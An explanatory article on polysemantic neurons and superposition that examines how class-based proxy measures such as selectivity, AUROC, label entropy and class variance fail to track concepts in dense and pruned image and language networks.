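# Proxy measures of neuron polysemanticity and how they compare with concept labels in dense and pruned networks

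## What is a polysemantic neuron, and why is polysemanticity measured indirectly?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons complicate interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network has learned and how it produces its outputs. If each neuron responded to only one thing, researchers could interpret a network one neuron at a time. Researchers usually estimate polysemanticity from easily computed statistics of a neuron's responses, such as how well its activity separates one class of images from all the others, and use them to compare neurons, layers or whole networks. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compares image classifiers that keep all their weights with pruned versions that have 70% or 90% of the weights removed. The value of such comparisons depends on whether the statistics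 track the concepts a neuron responds to, and on what counts as one concept.

### Neurons, concepts and features

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, layer by layer, and a neuron is one position in such a list. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models. It treats each coordinate of the vector inside a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block as a neuron. The MLP block is the part of each layer that processes every word or image patch separately. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image, a neuron usually means one channel, which is the output of one filter across all positions.

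The number that a neuron produces for a particular input is its activation. The neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to the result:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. A common choice of φ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists some odd neurons from the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Neuron 1929 activates strongly on lipstick and wild boars, neuron 696 on hedge mazes and toy terriers, and neuron 1506 on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks along the edge, but it is harder to see what the birds have in common with them. *Interpreting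 Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, and credits Olah and colleagues with popularising it in 2017 through a neuron that responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. Neuroscientists usually call this behaviour mixed selectivity.

A concept is a property of the input that people can name and label, such as lipstick or wild boars. A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, whether or not people have a name for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) uses "concept" more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including ones with no natural human description. The narrower sense is more useful for measurement because annotators can only label what has a name.

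The definition of a feature is not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that if any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is one, although it looks like a mixture of two. If only properties that humans can understand count, the definition excludes anything a protein-folding network may have learned about chemistry before chemists did. Elhage and colleagues lean towards calling a property a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it, and admit that this is slightly circular.

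Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if its activation is large on inputs that contain one concept and on inputs that contain another, and if changing those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts. Response statistics provide evidence only about the first condition. A neuron might activate strongly for wild boars even if nothing later in the network uses that activation, and we would have to intervene on the activation to find this out.

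### Polysemanticity and superposition

People often treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, but the difference matters a good deal for measurement. Polysemanticity is an observation about one neuron, while superposition is an explanation that concerns a whole layer. In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

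The outputs of a layer with m neurons can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. In the simplest account, each feature has a direction wᵢ in that space and a current value fᵢ, and the layer's activation is the sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … over all features. If a feature's direction lies along one axis, a single neuron carries that feature. At most m directions can be perpendicular to one another, so with more than m features, some directions must overlap. Measuring the activation along one of these directions also picks up part of the features that overlap with it, which is called interference.

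Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Three features, whose values are never negative, are represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one is active, with value t, the reading along its own direction is t and the readings along the other two are −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so all three values are recovered exactly from two dimensions. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their directions cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because features are then rarely active together.

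When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, such as three features on two neurons, at least one neuron must help represent more than one feature. Superposition in a layer of neurons therefore produces polysemantic neurons, as long as the features that share a neuron are unrelated. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition.

A neuron may be polysemantic because the features lie at an angle to the neurons. Suppose two features each align with one of two neurons. Rotating the features by 45 degrees gives the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron now responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, no information is lost, and there are still exactly as many features as dimensions. This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neuron responses. In a layer without a nonlinear function,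 the next layer's weights can undo such a rotation, so it need not change the network's output. A function like ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the axes special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Polysemanticity can also arise by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2023) shows that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own. Weights are random before training, so a neuron may happen to be the best available match for two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both matches. The paper identifies regularisation (a penalty that keeps activations or weights small) and noise among the causes. Adding neurons makes chance overlaps rarer but does not eliminate them. If each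 of n features starts out closest to one of m neurons at random, any given pair lands on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A thousand features therefore give about 500 shared starts on a thousand neurons, and about 50 on ten thousand. Training separates some of these pairs, and the overlap that remains is called incidental polysemanticity. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper establishes this mechanism in stylised settings and also observes it in trained models.

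Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, though this is partly a matter of terminology. Elhage and colleagues note that word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a language model's input, can hold more features than they have dimensions. They typically reserve the word "neuron" for layers where a nonlinear function singles out individual coordinates. Embeddings have no such function, so they can have superposition but have no neurons to be polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues also found that monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can both form in small trained networks. Finding a few neurons of either kind does not establish whether the layer has superposition. A statistic that examines one neuron at a time can at best measure polysemanticity, not superposition.

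### One concept or several?

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on how broadly concepts are defined, which its activations don't determine. Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron responding to both cats and dogs is monosemantic at the level of mammals but polysemantic at the level of species. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) raises the same difficulty with airplanes and airports, which could be two concepts or one, "aviation".

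*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tries to distinguish polysemantic neurons from "faceted" ones, which respond to different things that share a meaning. A neuron for knives, forks and spoons is faceted, while a neuron for dice and poetry is polysemantic. The paper acknowledges that this distinction is subjective for now, because nobody has precisely defined what it means to share a meaning. The definition from Barez and colleagues requires only two distinct concepts, which would make the cat-and-dog neuron polysemantic, although their surrounding discussion refers to concepts that appear unrelated.

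*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that researchers studying language models have overlooked whether the inputs behind an apparently mixed response share a word form. A neuron that fires on both river banks and savings banks looks polysemantic if one counts meanings, but it may just be responding to the word "bank". More generally, a neuron that seems to mix several concepts may respond to a single feature that people have no name for, in which case it looks polysemantic only because the list of labels is incomplete.

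Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic also depends on how much evidence is examined. Dravid and colleagues gave a vision-language model the images that most activated a neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The share of neurons judged monosemantic fell as the number of images rose from 2 to 50. However, the gap between the two groups of neurons they wanted to compare stayed stable, which suggests that relative comparisons can hold even where absolute counts mean little. This gives some support for comparing networks, provided that the level of detail and the procedure are the same for both.

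### Pruning and the two expectations about it

Pruning means setting a chosen share of a trained network's weights to zero. That share is the network's sparsity, which is different from the feature sparsity described above. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda, a more recent method, multiplies the magnitude of each weight by the size of its input activation, then removes the weights with the smallest products among those that feed the same output. For example, a weight of 0.1 on an input of typical size 10 has a product of 1, and a weight of 0.5 on an input of typical size 1 has a product of 0.5. Wanda would remove the weight of 0.5 first, while magnitude pruning would remove the weight of 0.1 first.

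Heavy pruning lowers accuracy, so researchers usually train the network further afterwards. Zhang does this for DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on the thousand-class image collection ImageNet-1k. Zhang either finetunes the pruned network, which continues ordinary training on the class labels, or distills it, which trains it without labels to imitate the outputs of the dense network (the original, with all its weights). After this training, the networks at 70% sparsity come within a few percentage points of the dense model's accuracy, and those at 90% fall about twenty points short. Further training changes even an unpruned network, so Zhang also gives a dense copy the same finetuning. Comparing the pruned networks with this finetuned dense control separates the effect of pruning from the effect of extra training.

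Many would guess that pruning reduces the number of concepts per neuron, because a neuron that has lost 70% of its incoming weights has fewer sources to mix. Zhang notes that researchers often expect sparse networks to be easier to interpret, and cites Gao and colleagues, who trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero. On simple tasks, the smallest set of connected parts that could do the task had about 16 times fewer connections than in comparable dense models. This is suggestive evidence at most, because those models were sparse during training, whereas a pruned network first learned its features while dense. The comparison also counted connections rather than concepts, and the inputs that survive pruning may already be mixtures.

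The opposite expectation, that each neuron ends up with more concepts, starts from capacity. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) assigns each feature a share of the layer between 0 and 1, and the shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the notation above, the share of feature i is

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a share of 1. In the example of three features in a plane, each has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, and the three shares add up to exactly 2. If pruning takes capacity away, the argument goes, the features that remain must share more.

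But the bound counts dimensions, and removing single weights leaves every neuron in place. Arguing that fewer weights lead to more polysemanticity requires a claim about computation. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs a minimum number of parameters to compute outputs it could store far more compactly. They warn that applying the proof to pruning would require showing that the network's task meets its assumptions. Capacity theory also allows a network to drop a feature altogether, and in the 2022 analysis many features get no capacity. A pruned network that loses a concept this way could have less polysemantic neurons but worse accuracy.

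Both expectations might hold in the same network. Dravid and colleagues found that as models grow, neurons that recur across independently trained models become more selective, while the rest do not. That result concerns model size, not pruning, but it shows how an average over all neurons can hide changes that differ between groups of neurons.

### Why researchers fall back on proxies

Counting the concepts behind each neuron before and after pruning would decide between the expectations, but nobody can read that count off a trained network. According to Dravid and colleagues, the underlying feature directions are not directly available in real models, so researchers have relied on proxies, such as the inputs that activate a neuron most. Human labels for concepts are also scarce. An ordinary image classification dataset gives each picture one class, such as "zebra", and doesn't record whether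 the picture contains stripes, grass or a wheel. Because class labels are already in the data, statistics over classes are the practical option for most researchers.

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to try to recover the features themselves. They record a layer's activations h on a large amount of unlabelled data and train a simple network to reproduce them. The SAE computes a list of numbers z, usually much longer than h, and rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per entry of z. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps all but a few entries at zero on any one input. Researchers hope that each entry then follows one feature, even where every neuron mixes several. Theory only partly supports this. Cui, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, find that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true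 features outside special conditions, because some features shrink or vanish. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An SAE's output is therefore another estimate that needs to be checked.

Such a check requires ground truth, which researchers get in two ways. They can plant features by building the data or the model out of known ones, as in toy models of superposition and in the explicit data-generating process of *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026). They can also use concept annotation, in which people mark which concepts an input contains, and for images often where, and then compare a neuron's activations with the marks. Zhang instead scores neurons against ImageNet's class labels, by how well each neuron separates a class and how many classes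 it responds to.

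## What do selectivity, entropy and response variance measure?

Statistics based on class labels describe how a neuron's activation varies within and between classes. The class selectivity index and AUROC compare one class with all the others, label entropy estimates how many classes share the activation, and class variance uses only the images of a single class. None of these statistics counts concepts, and each can mislead in a different way. The worked examples in this section use invented numbers to show how.

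### Which activations go into the measures

All of these statistics use one number per neuron and image, but image networks produce many. A channel in a convolutional network has an activation at every position in the image. A vision transformer such as DeiT-III cuts the image into 196 patches and processes a vector, called a token, for each one. It also has a CLS token, which gathers information from the patches and feeds the final classifier, so each neuron has 197 activations per image.

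*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) averages a channel's activation over all positions. Zhang uses the CLS activation for AUROC, and the peak activation over the patches for label entropy and class variance. The peak can pick up a small object wherever it appears. If a neuron's activation is 10 on one patch and 0 on the other 195, the peak is 10 but the average is only about 0.05. But that one patch might show grass behind a school bus, and the peak would still count as a response to the class "school bus".

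AUROC can conflict with the other two measures for reasons unrelated to polysemanticity, because it is computed from a different token. For example, a neuron might respond reliably to wheels in the patches while its CLS activation carries no information about wheels.

The two versions of Zhang's paper also define the peak differently. The first version takes the highest signed response, so a neuron whose response to an image falls far below zero looks inactive. The revision takes the largest absolute response for label entropy, which also counts strong negative activations.

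The choice of neurons matters as well. For each class, the revised version of Zhang's paper scores the 50 neurons in the last MLP block that seem to matter most for that class. The estimate for neuron u and class c is

|∂z_c/∂h_u · (h_u − h̄_u)|

where z_c is the network's score for the class, h_u is the neuron's activation and h̄_u is its mean. This approximates how much the class score would change if the neuron were stuck at its mean. The block has 3,072 neurons, and 50 choices for each of 1,000 classes makes 50,000, so the average neuron gets chosen about 16 times. The resulting averages describe neurons that affect the output, weighted by how many classes they matter for. They don't describe a typical neuron in the layer.

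### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted their index from neuroscience. They compute a neuron's mean activation on each class in the test set, then compare the highest class mean, μ_max, with the mean over all the other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

For example, a neuron with class means of 9, 1, 1 and 1 has a selectivity of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. The index is 0 if the mean is the same for every class and 1 if the neuron is active on only one class.

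These limits hold only when activations can't be negative. If the highest class mean is 1 and the mean over the rest is −0.5, the formula gives 1.5/0.5 = 3. Morcos and colleagues used networks with ReLU, which rules this out. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) uses the same index and also measures activations after the nonlinear function. For a vision transformer whose activations can be negative, the index needs adjustment to be meaningful.

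Morcos and colleagues point out another limitation of class selectivity, that a neuron with a little information about every class gets a low score. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, lowered class selectivity but raised mutual information.

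Neither result shows that the neurons became more polysemantic. Mutual information is often higher for neurons that respond to many classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, a neuron that is on for exactly one class has about 0.011 bits of mutual information, while a neuron that is on for exactly 500 has 1 bit. Those 500 classes might have nothing in common, or they might be all the classes with some shared property, such as being an animal.

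Inactive neurons need separate treatment. Morcos and colleagues note that a channel that never activates has a selectivity of 0. A channel that responds equally to everything gets the same score. If two networks have different numbers of inactive neurons, their average selectivity can differ even when the active neurons behave identically. Zhang chooses neurons by their effect on the class score, which largely avoids this problem because an activation that never changes has an estimated effect of zero.

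A selective neuron also isn't necessarily important. When Morcos and colleagues silenced neurons one at a time in a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Measuring selectivity therefore can't replace the interventions required by Barez and colleagues' definition.

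### AUROC and discriminability

AUROC compares individual images instead of class means. Take a random image x from the target class and a random image y from any other class. AUROC is the probability that the neuron activates more on x, counting ties as half:

A = P(a(x) > a(y)) + ½ P(a(x) = a(y))

Suppose the activations are 3 and 5 on two images of the class, and 1 and 4 on two other images. There are four ways to pair a class image with a non-class image, and the class image has the higher activation in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means every class image produces a higher activation than every non-class image.

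An AUROC below 0.5 means that the neuron tends to be less active on the class than elsewhere. This can be just as informative, since a neuron that goes quiet for zebras still helps to tell zebras apart. Zhang selects neurons by the size of their effect, so the selection includes many that lower the class score, and the mean AUROC in the dense DeiT-III is only 0.351. Averaging those values with the values of neurons that promote the class would cancel out much of the separation. Zhang therefore uses discriminability:

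D = max(A, 1 − A)

Taking the maximum means that discriminability can't be lower than 0.5, so random deviations in either direction raise it. With the 50 images per class in ImageNet's validation set, a neuron unrelated to the class would have an average discriminability of about 0.53. This bias affects every network in much the same way, so it shouldn't matter much for comparisons, but it makes small departures from 0.5 hard to interpret.

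AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change it. It also doesn't measure how large the differences between activations are. If a neuron's activation is 10.1 on every zebra and 10.0 on everything else, its AUROC for zebras is 1, although its class selectivity index is only about 0.005. AUROC would be the better guide if later weights amplify that small difference; otherwise, the index would be.

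For polysemanticity, the bigger problem is the number of classes. Suppose a neuron fires equally on cats and dogs and is silent on everything else. Its AUROC for cats compares cat images with all the others, and only the dogs tie, with each tie counting as half. If there are four equally common classes, a third of the other images are dogs, so the AUROC is 1 − ½ × ⅓ = 0.833. If there are 1,000, only one in 999 of the other images is a dog, so the AUROC is 1 − 1/1,998 = 0.9995, which is almost indistinguishable from that of a neuron that responds only to cats.

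More generally, a neuron that fires equally on k out of C equally common classes has an AUROC of

A = 1 − (k − 1) / (2(C − 1))

for each class it fires on. To get down to 0.853, the average discriminability of the selected neurons in Zhang's dense model, such a neuron would have to fire on about 295 of the 1,000 classes. It is more likely that the activations on the target class overlap with those on other images. A neuron that fires on only half of the cat images, and on nothing else, has an AUROC of 0.75. With many classes, AUROC therefore penalises a neuron heavily for missing some images of a class, and hardly at all for responding to a second class.

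Incomplete labels can also cause trouble for related measures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests measures that compare neurons with labels by removing some of the labels or adding extra ones. Scoring the cat-and-dog neuron only against cats is much like removing half of its correct labels. In the reported settings, ordinary correlation passed these tests at least 97% of the time, while Spearman's rank correlation passed 27% to 100% of the time. Spearman's correlation also discards the size of activations, and for a fixed set of labels it is a rescaled version of AUROC if no activations are tied. The results don't transfer directly to AUROC, because changing the labels also changes the scaling, but they are a reason to be careful with measures that use only ranks.

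### Label entropy

Label entropy is more useful for counting classes, because it looks at all of them together. For each class c, we add up a neuron's activations over the images of that class and divide by the total over all classes. This gives the class's share, P(c). The entropy is then

H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where the sum runs over all classes and a share of zero contributes nothing. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. If one class accounts for all the activation, H = 0, and if 1,000 classes have equal shares, H = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91. Zhang treats a lower entropy as a sign of a more interpretable neuron.

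*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses a similar measure. Its index is based on the class labels of the images that activate a neuron most, with each label weighted by the image's relative activation. The index is 1 when all the top images belong to a single class and 0 when each belongs to a different class. Because it uses only the top images, it excludes weak responses, while label entropy includes every response.

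Entropy is easier to interpret after exponentiation. If k classes have equal shares of a neuron's activation, the entropy H is ln k, so exp(H) = k. If the shares are unequal, exp(H) is the number of equally strong classes that would produce the same entropy, called the effective number of classes. A neuron with 90% of its activation on cats and 10% on dogs has an entropy of 0.33 nats and 1.38 effective classes. The selected neurons in Zhang's dense model average 3.23 nats, which corresponds to about 25 effective classes.

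The table compares the measures for idealised neurons that fire equally on some of 1,000 equally common classes and are silent on the rest.

| Classes the neuron fires on | AUROC for one of them | Class selectivity index | Label entropy (nats) | Effective classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9995 | 0.998 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.9955 | 0.982 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.820 | 4.61 | 100 |

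When a neuron responds to ten classes instead of one, AUROC and the class selectivity index barely change, but the effective number of classes increases tenfold. Label entropy would be the obvious measure if polysemanticity only meant responding to several classes.

However, entropy depends only on each class's share of the response, not on what the classes are. A neuron that responds equally to cats and dogs has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does one that responds equally to cats and trucks. Most people would call the cat-and-truck neuron more clearly polysemantic, since cats and dogs are both furry four-legged pets.

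Entropy also depends on a neuron's background activation. If a neuron's mean activations for four classes are 8, 0, 0 and 0, all the activation belongs to one class and the entropy is 0. Adding 2 to every activation makes the means 10, 2, 2 and 2. The shares become 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, and the entropy rises to 1.07 nats, or 2.9 effective classes. The class selectivity index falls from 1 to 0.67. The AUROC does not change, because every image keeps its rank.

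This shift need not change what the network computes, because adjusting the constants in the next layer can cancel the extra 2 exactly. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have quite different label entropies.

The effect gets much larger with more classes. Suppose that a neuron's mean activation is 8 on one class and 0 on 999 others, and that we add 0.1 to each mean. The favoured class now has a mean of 8.1, but the other means sum to 99.9. The favoured class's share is therefore only 7.5%, and the effective number of classes rises from 1 to about 777, even though the activations would still look like those of a neuron for one class. The neurons in Zhang's dense model must typically have mean activations near zero on most classes, because their entropy averages only 3.23 nats. Even so, a small change in background activation after pruning or finetuning could change their entropy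 considerably.

The highest of 196 patch responses is usually above the average, so using peaks tends to raise the background. Signed peaks can also give a class a negative total and therefore a negative share, which has no real logarithm. Absolute values avoid this, but they make a neuron with an activation of +8 on cats and −8 on trucks look the same as one with +8 on both. That seems reasonable if we want to know which classes a neuron responds to, though it hides that the responses are in opposite directions.

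### Class variance

Class variance measures how consistently a neuron responds to images of the same class. Despite its name, it is a ratio of the standard deviation to the mean:

class variance = σ_c / μ_c

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the responses on class c and μ_c is their mean. Statisticians call this ratio the coefficient of variation. Zhang follows the usual reading that lower values are better, on the idea that an interpretable neuron should respond similarly to similar images.

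This idea fails for neurons that detect parts of objects. Suppose wheels are visible in half of the pictures of cars, and a perfect wheel detector has an activation of 10 when there is a wheel and 0 when there isn't. Over all the car images, its mean activation and standard deviation are both 5, so its class variance is 1. A neuron whose activation is always 5 has a standard deviation of 0 and therefore a class variance of 0. The neuron that carries no information gets the ideal score, while the wheel detector is scored as inconsistent.

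If a detector has a fixed activation when its concept is present and 0 otherwise, its class variance depends only on p, the proportion of the class's images that contain the concept:

class variance = √((1 − p) / p)

A concept that appears in 90% of the images gives 0.33, and one that appears in 20% gives 2. For a clean detector, then, class variance measures how common the concept is within the class, which is a property of the dataset. Class variance can't show whether the neuron also responds to something unrelated in other classes, because it doesn't use images from those classes.

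Dividing by the mean also causes problems. In the earlier example, the favoured class had a mean of 8, so a standard deviation of 4 on that class gives a class variance of 4/8 = 0.5. Adding 2 to every activation raises the mean to 10 but leaves the standard deviation at 4, so the class variance falls to 0.4. This harmless shift makes the neuron look more interpretable by class variance, but less interpretable by label entropy. The ratio can also become very large when the mean is close to zero. With a standard deviation of 4 and a mean of 0.1, the class variance is 40. This could easily happen for neurons that suppress a class, because they may barely activate on it.

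### Versions for text

For language models, similar measures can use words instead of image classes. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained models that keep only the 64 largest activations in most layers and set the rest to zero. They used two kinds of entropy to compare the neurons in these models with those in ordinary language models.

Token entropy is label entropy with tokens in place of classes. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and these models had a vocabulary of 32,000. Takahashi and colleagues say the shares are based on a neuron's average response to each token, but their formula divides by the number of tokens in the whole corpus, not by the number of times the token occurs. Common tokens therefore get larger shares. A neuron that responds equally strongly to "the" and "giraffe" would appear to respond almost only to "the".

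Token entropy was between 6 and 7 in the layers that kept only the largest activations, compared with 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers of the ordinary model. Takahashi and colleagues take this to mean that the neurons became more specialised. They may well be right, but setting most activations to zero also removes the weaker background activations, which would lower the entropy even if each neuron's strongest responses stayed the same.

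Semantic entropy tries to take account of meaning. For each neuron, Takahashi and colleagues first select the tokens with an average activation above a threshold, which they set at 70% of the 99.9th percentile of all the averages. They then compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of these tokens. Each pair gets a weight equal to the product of the two tokens' frequencies. Finally, they sort the similarities into 1,000 bins and calculate

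H_sem = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of the total weight in bin i. The result is in bits and can be at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. The average was between 3.0 and 3.7 for the models that kept only the largest activations, and 4.3 to 4.4 for the ordinary models.

Semantic entropy measures how much the similarities between a neuron's tokens vary, not how high they are. A low value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the tokens are close in meaning, which is how Takahashi and colleagues interpret it. Suppose a neuron responds to ten equally common, unrelated tokens, and every pair of different tokens has the same low similarity. These pairs all fall into one bin, and the pairs that match a token with itself fall into another, so the semantic entropy is only 0.47 bits. Now suppose another neuron responds to ten equally common animal names, some more closely related than others, and the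 45 pairs of different names all fall into different bins. Its semantic entropy is 5.4 bits, although its tokens clearly belong together.

These examples are extreme. In practice, similarities between unrelated tokens also vary, and a set of near-synonyms might well have a narrower range than a random set of words. But even a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has the same entropy as one that responds to cats and trucks. If each neuron's two tokens are equally common, half the weight goes to pairs that match a token with itself and half to the mixed pair. The entropy is then 1 bit for both neurons, as long as the mixed pair's similarity falls in a different bin from a perfect match. A measure would have to use the similarity itself to distinguish them, as some embedding-based measures do.

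Semantic entropy may still help identify neurons for closer inspection. Takahashi and colleagues chose neurons with low entropy, labeled them from their top tokens, and then added a constant to one neuron's activation at a time while the model wrote a story. Increasing a "work" neuron's activation produced text about a power plant and a challenging project, and increasing a "number" neuron's activation produced a jumble of number words. This is evidence that those neurons affect the text as their labels suggest. To show that the entropy score predicts this, one would also need to test neurons with high entropy.

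### Why class labels are not concepts

Using several measures together compensates for some of these weaknesses. A neuron's response to a second class changes its label entropy but barely affects its AUROC. Adding a constant to every activation moves label entropy and class variance in opposite directions but leaves AUROC unchanged. A neuron with the same activation on every image gets the best possible class variance, but its AUROC of 0.5 and maximal entropy show that it carries no information about the class.

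No combination of these measures can make up for what the labels leave out. The 100 ImageNet classes that Zhang uses to compare circuits include sports cars, school buses, fire engines, mountain bikes, steam locomotives and tractors, all of which have wheels. A wheel detector that responded equally to these six classes, and to nothing else, would have an entropy of 1.79 nats, or six effective classes. So would a neuron that responded equally, and only, to six other classes in the set: pizzas, violins, volcanoes, hedgehogs, laptops and castles. If the two neurons' activations on their six classes had the same distribution, then AUROC, the class selectivity index, label entropy and class variance would be identical for both, even though the first neuron detects a single clear concept and the second is highly polysemantic.

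These measures can also make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic. In a dataset where stripes and dry grass both appear almost only in pictures of zebras, a neuron that responds separately to each would look like a neuron for zebras. Its entropy would be close to zero, even though the two features are unrelated. If both appear in nearly every zebra picture, its AUROC would also be high and its class variance low.

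Researchers who use these measures know about this gap. Morcos and colleagues note that a class can be seen as a very abstract feature, but they did not measure selectivity for other features and left open whether their results would hold for those. The first version of Zhang's paper lists as a limitation that it relies on selectivity, entropy and SAE features instead of concept annotations. Distinguishing the wheel detector from the neuron for pizzas and violins would require labels that mark where the wheels are.

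## Do the measures work when the true features are known?

When researchers plant features in their data, they know which ones are present in every input, and in a small model they can read from the weights which neurons respond to which features. They can therefore measure polysemanticity by counting the features each neuron responds to, and check a proxy against that count.

### Counting features in a toy model

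Elhage and colleagues generate inputs x that consist of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compresses the n values into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the experimenters assign. After training, the experimenters calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature gets, which equals the capacity share Cᵢ from the discussion of pruning.

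With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on how sparse the features are.

| Sparsity of the features | What the network learns | Share of a dimension for each feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 80% | The four most important features, in two opposite pairs | ½, ½, ½, ½, 0 |
| 90% | All five features, as a pentagon | ⅖, ⅖, ⅖, ⅖, ⅖ |

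The shares add up to 2 in every row. In a regular pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. The squared cosines of these angles are about 0.095 and 0.655. Including the 1 for the feature itself, they sum to 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so the share is 1/2.5 = ⅖. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are absent, the readings are 0.31 for its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative constant b can remove the small positive ones. This fails when several features are active at once, but at 90% sparsity that happens on only about 8% of inputs.

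These shares describe the layer, not its neurons, because rotating the whole pentagon doesn't change them. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues also apply a ReLU to the compressed layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). Each weight in W then connects one known feature to one neuron, and a neuron is polysemantic if it has substantial weights for more than one feature.

They trained such networks with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active on at least half of the inputs, every neuron was monosemantic. With rarer features, monosemantic and polysemantic neurons appeared in the same layer. When features were active on at most 4% of inputs, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each neuron carries four features.

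A larger network, with 100 features and 40 neurons, learned to compute absolute values. Many of its neurons had one large weight for a main feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker ones come from several. A measure that uses only the images with the highest activations, like the 2017 selectivity index, would make these neurons look monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have found the same pattern in language models, where many neurons seem interpretable until one examines their weaker activations.

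### Testing metrics for sparse autoencoders

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* defines polysemanticity for SAE entries instead of neurons. Activations are again sums of directions, v₁ to vₙ, but each concept is now either present or absent, and a known probability distribution determines which combinations occur. For an SAE with m entries that have directions d₁ to dₘ, polysemanticity is

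P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxₗ cos²(dᵢ, vₗ))

An entry that points along a single concept contributes 0 to the sum. If the concepts are perpendicular, an equal mixture of two contributes ½, and an equal mixture of k contributes 1 − 1/k. The definition treats a mixture of cats and dogs the same as a mixture of cats and trucks, because only the directions matter. It also does not penalize duplicates, so an SAE whose entries all follow the same concept gets a perfect score of 0.

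With known concepts, the paper can work out when a mixed entry is the best choice. Suppose an SAE has two entries for three concepts, i, j and k. It could use one entry for j and one for k, and leave out i. Or it could use one entry for i and j together, active only when both are present, and the other for k. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, which include perpendicular concepts, the mixed version has a lower error exactly when

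p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk

where each p is the probability that precisely those concepts are present. The left side is how often j occurs with i, and the right side is how often j occurs without i. If 60% of the pictures with a number plate also show a wheel, a combined entry for plates and wheels does better than an entry for plates alone. The mixture then results from the data and the small number of entries, and better training wouldn't remove it.

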